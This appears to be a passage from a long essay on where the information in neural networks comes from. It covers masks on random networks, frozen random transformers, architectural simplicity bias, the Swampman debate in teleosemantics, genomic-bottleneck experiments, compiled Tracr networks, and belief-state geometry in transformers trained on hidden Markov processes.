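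Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.75 and the random network offers four connections in its place, with weights 0.6, −0.3, 0.45 and −0.8. Keeping the first three gives a sum of exactly 0.75. Four connections have 16 possible subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. Each extra connection roughly doubles the number of available sums and halves the typical error, so the number of connections needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

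### Where the information lies

The list of which weights to keep is called a *mask*. In a network with 10 million weights, the number of ways to keep exactly half of them is the binomial coefficient "10 million choose 5 million". A mask that picks one of these takes

log₂ C(10,000,000, 5,000,000) ≈ 9,999,988 bits

or almost exactly one bit per weight. Nobody has trained the weights, but the search can write up to 10 million bits into the mask.

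The situation resembles a library that holds every possible book of a million characters. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each character takes 5 bits, so there are 2^5,000,000 books and a catalogue number takes 5 million bits, as many as the book itself. The library contains next year's best novel, but to find it a reader needs a catalogue number with as much information as the novel.

The same conclusion follows from the definition of mutual information. Let D be the dataset, W the random weights and M the mask. The information that the weights and mask together hold about the dataset is

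I(D; W, M) = I(D; W) + I(D; M | W)

The first term on the right is zero because the weights were drawn without using the data. The whole amount is therefore in the second term, the information the mask adds for someone who already has the weights. It can't exceed the mask's length, about 10 million bits. Only the mask depends on the data, even though it may be unreadable without the weights, just as the coin toss c = a XOR b reveals nothing about b to someone who doesn't know a.

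The 10 million bits are an upper bound, because many masks may work equally well. Suppose one mask in 2^1,000 is good enough. The sender and receiver could agree on a random order in which to try masks, and the sender could then send the position of the first good one, which takes about 1,000 bits. In general, if a fraction q of all masks works, about −log₂ q bits are enough. The quantity −log₂ q is also the KL divergence from the previous section, with all masks equally likely before the search and all good masks equally likely after it.

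For the Wide ResNet-50, a mask that keeps 30% of the 69 million weights can hold about 61 million bits. That equals 2.8 bits for each trained weight in ResNet-34, which is similar to the capacity per weight that researchers have measured in trained language models. It is also nearly five times the 12.8 million bits needed to list the correct labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Nobody knows how many of the 61 million bits are necessary, but the mask has more than enough capacity to store whatever the search learned from the labels.

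*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about better ways to search for masks, but one of its comparisons shows the mask's contribution directly. Each mask removed about 90% of the random weights in a small network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten kinds. A random mask scored 9%, about chance. Edge-popup and the paper's own method each found masks that scored about 78% on the same random weights.

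In another test, they trained the weights in the normal way with a method that removes connections during training. They then kept the mask but replaced the trained weights with the original random ones. With one such method the network still scored 76%, so the mask alone contained much of what the network learned in training. Masks from three other methods scored between 18% and 64%.

*LotteryCodec* applies the idea to image compression by searching a random network for a subnetwork that represents a picture. If the sender and receiver generate the same random network from a shared seed, sending the network takes almost no data, but the compressed file has to include the choice of subnetwork.

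### What the lottery ticket hypothesis claims

The search for untrained subnetworks grew out of the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. They suggested that a random network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network if trained alone from its original starting weights. The hypothesis is about how easily the subnetwork trains, so it leaves open whether the subnetwork can do anything before training.

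People often read more into the hypothesis than it claims. *What is there in the neural network before learning happens?*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it to describe training as uncovering a solution rather than creating one, and suggests that large networks work because a winning solution already exists somewhere in their random initialization.

This would describe ordinary training well only if an untrained network already had something like a unit that reliably detects dogs, so that training just had to make the rest of the network use its output. The experiments with masks don't show this, because removing a connection changes what a unit computes. A unit with weights 2, −3 and 1 outputs 0 when all its inputs are 1, but removing the −3 makes it output 3. Ramanujan's group also found that keeping nearly all of the weights gave random outputs, so the subnetwork's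 abilities were not visible in the full network's behaviour.

In an extreme case, every pair of units in a network could have many parallel connections, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their negatives. By removing connections, an engineer could give any pair any whole-number weight up to some limit, and so produce almost any network with that number of units. It would be odd to say that the original network already contained a dog detector, since in the same sense it contained detectors for everything else, and networks that label every dog a cat.

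A defender of the excavation view could reply that some solutions might be much easier to pick out of a random network than to build. If switching off ten connections turned a random network into a dog detector, most people would agree that the detector was already there. This is a reasonable test, but the theorem gives no reason to think that random networks pass it. In the subset example, each additional bit of the mask adds about one bit of precision to the target's weight, so picking out the weight takes about as many bits as writing it down.

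Finding the subnetworks also takes a lot of computing time. The double-scoring search takes about as much as ordinary training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that identifying the original kind of lottery ticket before training has not become practical, despite considerable effort.

### Random layers with trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze a transformer's layers at their random values and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings, and the output layer that turns the final activations into a prediction. They argue that if the network learns a task this way, the random layers can already do the task, and training only has to find how to encode the inputs and decode the outputs.

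With two layers and 1,024 activations per token, these random transformers scored 100% on four tasks: addition modulo 199 (where the count returns to zero after 198), ten-digit addition, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input, and checking whether parentheses balance. The trained embeddings can't just be a table of answers, because the modular addition test used number pairs that weren't in the training data, and there are far too many strings of up to 60 parentheses to store.

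But training did give the embeddings structure. For modular addition, the trained embeddings placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding a number means turning by some angle. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy on new sums was 0.4%, no better than guessing. So the network learned how to arrange the numbers during training, but its random layers already had some way to combine two positions on a circle.

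The random layers also had to be much wider than trained ones. With 16 activations per token, a random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition, compared with 97.2% for a fully trained network of the same width. Zhong and Andreas found that training the embeddings confines the activations to a small part of the space where the random layers happen to compute something suitable. A wider network has more such parts, just as it has more possible masks.

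In a test of where networks store facts, each network had to memorize a random table that assigned an arbitrary third number, the answer, to each pair of numbers from 1 to 512. Each answer takes 9 bits. The random layers can't have held any of the table, because it didn't exist when their weights were drawn. The random transformer memorized only 4.5% of the answers, or 0.41 bits per trained parameter. A fully trained transformer memorized 80.5%, or 2.88 bits per parameter.

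Results were mixed for language, which requires both procedures and facts. A random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights, trained on simple children's stories, wrote mostly grammatical but rambling text. It predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained network with only 0.7 million weights.

A task that works with frozen trained layers can fail with frozen random ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen random layers with six frozen layers of the same width from Gemma 4 31B, a trained Google model. The random layers did worse on copying and addition, and on a third task their training loss stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps.

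An even more extreme result puts the content of a task entirely in the prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a single random attention layer can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if it receives a suitable *soft prompt*, a list of vectors that need not correspond to real words. Their construction makes the layer compute a weighted average of known values:

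f(x) ≈ Σ kᵢ yᵢ / Σ kᵢ, where kᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Each vector in the prompt encodes one example, with input xᵢ and value yᵢ. The factor kᵢ is large when xᵢ is close to the new input x, and h sets how quickly kᵢ falls with distance. If the prompt contains the examples 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, and the new input is 2.5, both examples get the same factor, so the output is 6.5.

The prompt in this construction is a table of the function's values, adapted to the particular random weights. More accuracy requires a longer table. For a smooth function of one variable, eight times as many prompt vectors cut the bound on the squared error to about a quarter, but for a function of ten variables the same reduction takes about 4,096 times as many. The theorem holds for almost every draw of the weights and every function in the class, so the weights contribute only the averaging and can't be the source of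 any particular function.

That averaging is a property of attention rather than of one particular set of random weights. Zhong and Andreas's results also held across ten random starts, and they report that LSTMs, another type of network, lack the same ready-made procedures. Abilities shared by nearly all random transformers are better evidence about the architecture than about the weights.

### What an architecture favours

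The forum post that likens training to excavation also uses a better image from the philosopher Leibniz, who compared the mind to a block of veined marble. The block contains every statue that fits inside it, but the veins make some easier to carve than others.

One example is the *deep image prior*, which Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky described in 2018. They took an untrained convolutional network, gave it a fixed input of random noise, and adjusted its weights until its output matched a single damaged photograph. The network reproduced natural images much faster than it reproduced noise, because its design favours the kinds of local pattern that photographs have. By stopping early, the researchers could therefore recover a cleaner photograph than the one they had supplied, even though the network had never trained on any other image.

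*Weight-agnostic networks* test how much the pattern of connections can do by itself. As Ramanujan and colleagues describe, Gaier and Ha built networks in which every connection has the same weight, and performance hardly depends on its value. One of them recognized about 92% of handwritten digits in a standard test. However, Gaier and Ha found its connections through a search that rewarded good performance, so the connections can carry information about the task, just as a mask can. The result shows that a wiring diagram can hold a solution, but not that a standard architecture holds one before any search.

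A fairer test of standard architectures is to draw many sets of random weights and look at the functions they produce. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) fed random networks a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the outputs, for example by how well they compressed. With ReLU, the rule that replaces negative sums with zero, almost every random network computed a simple, slowly varying function. With other rules, such as a sine wave, the functions became much more complex as the networks got deeper or their weights grew larger. An untrained GPT-2 also tended to produce repetitive, compressible sequences of tokens.

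This *simplicity bias* is a form of prior information, and we can express it in bits. There are 256 ways to assign yes or no to the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no inputs. If all 256 functions are equally likely, it takes 8 bits to specify one. Suppose an architecture with random weights computes "always no" one time in eight, but computes *parity* (whether an odd number of inputs are yes) only one time in 4,096. Given this architecture, it takes 3 bits to specify "always no" and 12 to specify parity. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, some functions can take fewer than 8 bits only if others take more.

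Without such a bias, a network could not generalize. If all 256 functions are equally likely, knowing the answers for seven of the eight combinations still leaves two functions. These give different answers for the eighth, so a prediction is no better than a coin toss. Teney's group built a network that favours no frequency over any other, and found it "practically useless".

The bias toward simple functions helps when the task is simple but can hurt when it is complex. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that simple functions take up a comparatively large share of the possible weights, so a few random draws may be enough to find a network that fits data from such a function. Complex functions have exponentially smaller shares. When Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on rapidly varying versions of modular arithmetic, the networks could fit the training data perfectly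 but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded after the researchers tuned the scale of the activations. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes related work on parity and similar functions, in which researchers used transformers' strong bias toward simplicity to construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn.

An architectural bias takes far less information to specify than a mask. Choosing ReLU over a sine wave takes a few bits and a whole architecture takes a few pages of code, while the mask on the Wide ResNet-50 takes up to 61 million bits. The description of an ordinary architecture is therefore too short to include the details of a particular dataset, but it can reflect broad regularities shared by many datasets. Teney's group suggests that ReLU and similar components became popular because researchers collectively kept what worked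 on real data. If so, the architecture of an untrained network contains information by origin about the world, through the researchers' choices.

### How much of the starting point survives

A bias in random networks matters for trained ones only if training preserves it. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) trained image networks of the same design from random weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent in small steps, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of their training data, but their accuracy on new pictures ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this.

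A more typical training setup, with larger steps, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the pictures, eliminated the difference and reached 94.2% accuracy. Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each weight, also removed most of the difference. So the effect of the starting weights depends on the training method.

Das and colleagues varied only the size of the starting weights. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so their result doesn't show that training erases the architecture's bias. Teney's group has some evidence that this bias persists. They took an architecture that favours simple functions and started training from weights that computed a complex one, and training did not lead to a complex solution.

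## Does it matter how the structure got there?

Architecture, starting values and training all affect a network's final weights. But the weights are just a list of numbers, which some other process could in principle produce. Suppose an engineer trains a network to tell photographs of spiders from photographs of flies, and a random number generator happens to give a second network of the same design exactly the same weights. Does the second network contain the same information as the trained one?

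The participant in *Spider Brains and Knowledge* who brought up identical networks thought that they must contain the same information, whatever their origins. One opponent replied that a hurricane and a bulldozer can do the same thing to a building, and that Beethoven and a parrot could whistle the same tune with different brains. These examples show that different causes or structures can have the same result. They don't show that the same structure can contain different information, which is what the opponent needed. (The participant invited the confusion by also suggesting that the same information has to take the same structure. That is false even of artificial networks. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same.)

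### What identical weights settle

Two networks with the same weights compute the same activations and outputs for every input, so a probe trained on one works equally well on the other. Mutual information between inputs and activations is the same for both networks, and so is usable information. If the trained network helps to compress one of its training photographs, the lucky network helps just as much. On the *structural view*, networks with the same structure have the same function and contain the same information, however that structure arose.

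The mutual information between weights and dataset gives a different answer. It depends on the procedure that produces the weights, so it can differ for two identical weight files. Suppose a coin toss decides between two training datasets, and the trained weights are file F for one and file G for the other. The trained file can carry 1 bit about the choice. Now suppose somebody who has never seen the datasets tosses another coin and writes down F for heads and G for tails. This file matches the trained one half the time, but it carries 0 bits about the choice. Even when the two files match, it doesn't help anyone work out which dataset was chosen.

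The lucky match is only a thought experiment for a large network. Coin tosses would produce a particular 16-million-bit file once in 2^16,000,000 attempts on average, so anyone who found a network that recites a novel could safely conclude that the novel had played some part in making it.

### Content that depends on history

Neither verdict settles whether the two networks have the same semantic content, the kind that can be true or false. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of philosophical theories, content depends on biological function, and function depends on history. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood because natural selection favored hearts for doing that.

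Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkey alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. A call represents the situation in which the listeners' response would help them survive. The leopard call is therefore about leopards even when a nervous monkey gives it by mistake.

For an artificial network, training is the obvious counterpart of natural selection, since it keeps weight changes that reduce the error. On this *historical view*, the trained network's output can mean "spider", but the lucky network's output means nothing, because no process favoured its weights for detecting spiders or anything else.

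Even if we know a structure's full history, it can be hard to say what it represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its surroundings are mostly food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that both the things' appearance and their being food contributed to selection, because frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. Other theorists focus on what the response was good for and say that the frog represents food.

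A trained network raises the same problem. If every spider in the training photographs sits on a web, a network can reduce its error by responding only to webs. Its output then means "web" if meaning depends on what the network responded to during training, but "spider" if it depends on what the engineer rewarded. The historical view therefore needs a rule about which part of the history determines meaning.

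### Swampman

The best-known objection to the historical view comes from a story that the philosopher Donald Davidson told in support of it in 1987. He imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson concluded that Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes.

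Ruth Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson cared about the creature's missing personal history, while she cared more about its missing evolutionary history. She argues that without that evolutionary history, none of Swampman's organs works properly or improperly, and thinking is no more the function of his brain than any other use it could serve, such as making soup.

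Everyone agrees that Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, since he wasn't there. But many people find it much harder to accept that he has no beliefs at all, not even that it is raining, because his brain would go through the same chemical processes as Davidson's and Davidson's family would find his remarks witty.

A natural alternative is that Swampman's dispositions determine what his thoughts are about. On this view, he thinks about Davidson's wife because he would react in the right way if he saw her. Millikan replies that we then have to say which circumstances count, since he would fail to react if she wore a good enough disguise and would react wrongly if a lookalike moved from Australia to Berkeley. Counting only *normal* circumstances does not help. For Davidson, these could be the circumstances in which he learned to recognize people, but Swampman has not learned anything.

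The lucky network has the same difficulty. It may answer "spider" to photographs of spiders and also to certain patterns of static. The trained network's training photographs give us a reason to treat photographs as its normal inputs and static as abnormal. Nothing in the lucky network's past gives us such a reason, although a user could decide what to use it for. Millikan's argument is a convincing objection to precise content without history, but it is less convincing as proof that Swampman has no content at all, since his thoughts might be vague about which woman they concern and still be about something.

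Millikan also argues that psychology doesn't apply to Swampman. We can learn about people in general by studying a few, because they belong to one species whose members inherit copied genes. Swampman probably has a salivation reflex, but only because he resembles Davidson, who has one because he is human. But Millikan accepts that Davidson and Swampman belong to one kind, defined by their inner structure. So her argument doesn't undermine the inference from a trained network to its identical twin, which is as reliable as an inference can be.

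Trying the intuition on a machine also weakens it. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that produces an exact replica of his old car, with a "fuel gauge" that doesn't respond to the fuel. Dretske thought there was no basis for calling the gauge broken, since nobody designed it to measure fuel. That seems right about gauges, but beliefs are harder, partly because Swampman may be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and that experience already looks like a state with content.

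### Imaginary cases and actual ones

Papineau offers a different defence of teleosemantics in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. He accepts the intuitions but denies that they count against the theory, which he compares to the discovery that water is H₂O. A thirsty traveller would drink some other liquid that looked, tasted and quenched thirst like water, but this does not refute the discovery, because it only identifies what plays water's role in the actual world. Teleosemantics is likewise a claim about the actual world, that the states which play the role of beliefs in it are products of selection.

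This explains why people might care more about a structure's role than its history. One of Papineau's examples is a brain implant that forms by accident overnight and restores a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs. The patient would have no reason to complain about its origins. Papineau also concedes that it would be wrong to kill Swamppeople for meat.

His defence depends on Swampman being fictitious. Actual counterexamples would threaten the theory, and if there were plenty of actual Swamppeople, it would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the objection can be rebuilt using real organisms, in which case calling Swampman fictitious does not answer it.

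Random networks can contain structure that was not selected for what it detects, such as the face-selective units in untrained AlexNet. But these units don't play anything like the role of a belief until a researcher finds them and trains a classifier on their responses, and by then the researcher has selected them.

If an engineer draws random weights until a network solves a task, the chosen network also has a history of selection. A real counterexample would be a network that does something complicated without anyone having looked for it, and such networks are extremely rare. Papineau's defence therefore holds up better for artificial networks than the ease of making random ones would suggest.

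### Blueprints, buildings and genes

Another challenge to the structural view comes from the spider thread, where the opponent contrasted a blueprint, which is information, with a building, which is not. The opponent added that asking how a spider could build a web without consulting information about webs was like asking how a building stays up without consulting its plans.

A surveyor can measure a finished building and redraw much of the plan, so correlation with the design can't be what separates a blueprint from a building. A more promising difference is that people make blueprints for builders to read. By this standard, a file of weights is both. It is a blueprint because a company can copy the file and another computer can use it to set up the same network. It is also a building because the running network uses the same numbers directly to compute its outputs, as a building uses its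 walls to hold up the roof.

Philosophers of biology have long disputed whether genes are blueprints in this sense. In 2000, the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that genes carry information in more than the statistical sense. He reasoned that a gene has its sequence because earlier copies of that sequence had useful effects on development, much as a writer chooses a word for its effect on the reader. He also pointed out that the link between a signal and its effect can be arbitrary in biology, as it is in language.

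Critics answered with the *parity objection* that environments carry information about an organism in the same causal sense that genes do. In many turtles, nest temperature determines the sex of the hatchlings. Suppose half the nests are warm and produce females, half are cool and produce males, and genetic differences have no effect. Temperature then carries 1 bit about a turtle's sex and its genes carry 0. In a species with sex chromosomes, the figures are reversed. Mutual information therefore gives no reason to say that genes contain information and environments don't.

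The objection is correct about mutual information, but it doesn't refute Maynard Smith, whose argument relied on selection. The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed that part of the argument into a theory of *inherited representations*. On his account, the genetic system has the function of passing information down the generations, and a developing organism reads it. If genes for thick fur spread because winters were cold, a cub that inherits them inherits a representation of cold winters and grows a thick coat. A cold day may also affect the cub's fur, but selection did not shape the weather to inform cubs. Shea allows that some inherited things other than DNA can also carry inherited representations.

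A genome that came together by chance would grow the same animal but, on Shea's account, would represent nothing. The genetic dispute therefore raises the same disagreement as the one over identical networks. But it also gives the opponent in the spider thread a better argument. Even if a spider's genes represent something about webs, the wiring they produce need not represent the same thing, because following instructions can produce something that isn't a set of instructions. Whether the wiring represents anything depends on what it does in the spider.

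### A small network that builds a large one

Genes can't list every connection in a large brain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the human genome holds about a billion bits, while the wiring of the human cortex takes at least 10^15, up to a million times as many. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its 302 neurons. At one bit per possible connection, the list needs about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million.

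Shuvaev's group calls the mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. Because of it, the human genome must contain rules for wiring rather than a wiring diagram. Simple rules such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a network of any size. The group doubted that rules this simple could give a spider its ability to build a web, and tested whether a compact set of rules could specify a network that performs a task.

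In one study, a small "genomic" network generated the weights of a larger one. Each unit in the larger network had a label of 10 binary digits. The genomic network took the labels of two units and produced the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected units produced all the weights.

To find a good genomic network, the researchers started with random weights in the larger network and repeated three steps 500 times:

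1. Train the larger network briefly on the task.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. Replace the larger network's weights with the ones that the genomic network generates.

The larger network for recognizing handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, generated weights that classified 94% of new digits correctly without further training. Ordinary training reached 98%. Even a genomic network with 613 parameters, 1,038 times fewer, reached 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, keeping the same values but changing their positions, accuracy fell to chance.

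For colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% after full training. The method also worked for networks that play video games. In one game, performance stayed almost perfect when the genomic network was about 3,500 times smaller.

At 32 bits per parameter, the digit network takes up about 20 million bits and its genomic network about 63,000. By the data-processing inequality, generating the weights can't add information about digits, so the generated weights hold at most 63,000 bits about them, however large the file. (This ignores ten values in the output layer, which the group did not compress.)

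The genomic network stored information that was fairly specific to its task. A network that started from weights generated for digits learned to classify clothing more slowly than one that started from random weights. But when the weights were generated for colour photographs, the first two layers helped a network learn to read house numbers, more than the same layers copied directly from a trained network did. The last two layers slowed learning.

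The experiment shows that a short description can be enough to build a network that works before it has learned anything itself. It does not model how evolution finds that description, because in each round the trained weights changed the "genome", as though a parent's memories altered the genes it passed on. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, although they think the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution.

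### A network with a known author

A network can also do a task even if neither training nor evolution produced its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights. Calculations at a single position in the text become ordinary layers, and operations that combine several positions become attention. Each variable in the program gets its own part of the activations.

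One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", a layer first marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Attention then averages the marks up to each position:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network holds no information about a training dataset, because it was never trained on one. It still has a function, since its programmer intended it to count. Lindner and colleagues say training could in principle produce the same weights, which would make the two networks a real example of identical networks with different histories.

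When researchers know the program a network was compiled from, they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. But the program reliably describes the network only if the weights haven't been changed. Lindner's group compressed some compiled networks by training a shared map that squeezed their activations into fewer dimensions. A network that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's. The original stored each number's target position by switching on one of several activations, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as the size of a single activation.

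Compiled networks are also much simpler than trained language models, so Lindner and colleagues regard them as a minimum test that a good interpretability method should pass, but that cannot fully validate the method.

### Is the recipe easier to understand?

For most networks, the only short description anyone has is of how to make them. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, the network has millions of weights that nobody can summarize. They suggest that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn, because the rules may be far simpler than the resulting connections.

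Their explanation is that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary details. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short rule would generate such facts. This fits the genomic-bottleneck results. Digits have a few regular shapes, which a small network can encode, but a network of the same size could not store everything people know about balloons.

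The training recipe is incomplete without the data, however, and it doesn't explain what the weights do. A person can understand every line of the training code and still not know whether the network responds to spiders or to webs. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand trained networks too. Sparse autoencoders have since given researchers partial and disputed descriptions of language models. The lucky network has no training recipe, so researchers could only study its weights.

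### When the history is needed

We can find out how a network will respond to an input, or whether a probe can read some property from its activations, without knowing the network's history. But we need its history to say whether training or an engineer put a structure there, and how much the weights reveal about which dataset someone used to train it. On the historical view, we also need it to say what the structure represents.

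How the structure got there can matter even to someone who cares only about performance, because it affects how to interpret a test score. Suppose a random network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. If it was the only network tested, the score is impressive, since guessing would succeed about once in a million attempts. But suppose someone tested about a million random networks on the same questions and kept the best. Even if they were all guessing independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got every answer right. The same weights could turn up in both cases and would do equally well on new questions, but only in the first case would the score be good evidence that they will do well.

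## Does a trained network contain the process that generated its data?

A network that predicts tomorrow's temperature might have stored many of the weather records it was trained on, or it might have learned something about how the weather changes. Researchers can estimate how many of a model's bits are specific to its dataset, but that figure doesn't show what the rest consist of. To test whether a network has learned the structure of a process, they need to know the process, so they usually invent a small one.

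No network can learn every detail of the process from the data. Suppose a process moves among hidden states, and an engineer replaces one state with two copies that behave identically. The data would look the same, so a network couldn't detect the change from them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same data. At most, a network can learn the smallest structure that accounts for what comes next.

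### Tracking a hidden state

A *hidden Markov model* moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Shai's group used one called Mess3, which has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits a letter. State 1 emits A 85% of the time and B or C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

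An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can't be certain of the state. The best they can do is keep a probability for each one. Shai's group calls this list of probabilities a *belief state*, although the term doesn't imply that a network believes anything. Before any letters arrive, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and after an A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the observer updates the belief as follows:

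| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After allowing for a possible move | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Times the probability of emitting B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by their total, 0.1632 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the old belief and η′ the new one. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting the token x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. If the letters had arrived in the opposite order, B and then A, the belief would have been (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). Counting the letters is therefore not enough.

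Three probabilities that sum to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point, and for Mess3 the points that an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The process has only three states, but an observer has to distinguish infinitely many beliefs about them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that two contexts whose beliefs are close together in the triangle lead to similar predictions about the whole future.

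The idea is older than language models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers in reinforcement learning and in computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, reached it independently.

### Finding the triangle in a transformer

Shai's group trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 activations per token, to predict the next letter in Mess3 sequences. The training data contained no hidden states or beliefs. The researchers then ran all the possible sequences through the network, calculated the correct belief for each, and fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations a to the belief b:

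b ≈ Wa + c

Here W is a 3 × 64 table of numbers and c is a list of three numbers. The mapped activations reproduced the triangle and its fractal pattern. The pattern persisted when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged gradually. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the best map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

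However, experiments on Mess3 can't show whether a network represents beliefs or just its predictions for the next letter. The probability that the next letter is A is always about 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same formula links each of the other letters to its own state. A linear map can therefore turn next-letter probabilities into beliefs, so activations that represented only those probabilities would pass the test.

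A second process, Random-Random-XOR, separates beliefs from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. For an observer who knows that a new group of three has just begun, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit is. But the second and third bits will match if the first is 0 and differ if it is 1, so a good predictor has to remember the first bit even though it doesn't help predict the second. Shai's group found that distances between pairs of beliefs recovered from the transformer closely matched the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

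The researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to recover these beliefs, because no single layer represented them well. A network can also predict well without its beliefs being linearly recoverable. Shai's group cites a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task perfectly without this property.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether the network merely stored its data, because nearly every possible input had probably come up in training. The network could take at most ten letters, and only 59,049 sequences of that length are possible, while the training run drew at least 64 million sequences from Mess3. The evidence against mere storage is that the activations for sequences with similar futures are close together. A table with a separate entry for each sequence could predict just as well without that arrangement. *Small transformers track Bayesian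 evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory of an ideal predictor does not specify how a network will generalize to sequences left out of its training.

Shai's group also did not test whether the network performs the update step by step. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, so it can't simply carry one belief forward from letter to letter. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as building up the full pattern by moving information within the triangle of beliefs.

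### Would an untrained network do as well?

Finding the pattern in a trained network is evidence of learning only if an untrained network lacks it. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compared networks before and after training. It tested transformers and three kinds of recurrent network (a network that reads a sequence one token at a time). The same linear fit gave large errors with random weights and small errors after training. In one case, the error fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 passes of training.

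In that case, a single quantum bit can generate the process, but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can. The networks ran on ordinary computers, so the result concerns the most compact description of the data, not quantum hardware. For this process, correct predictions correspond to points on a disc, so two coordinates are enough to specify each one. The trained networks' activations matched the disc much better than they matched the belief states of a conventional model that uses only the last three tokens.

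In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) got a different result with small transformers and a process with four hidden states. He varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. In the easiest version, a linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925. But a probe on an untrained transformer of the same design did nearly as well, and a probe given only the last four tokens did slightly better. The table gives the KL divergence between the recovered and true beliefs, so lower is better.

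| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Last four tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

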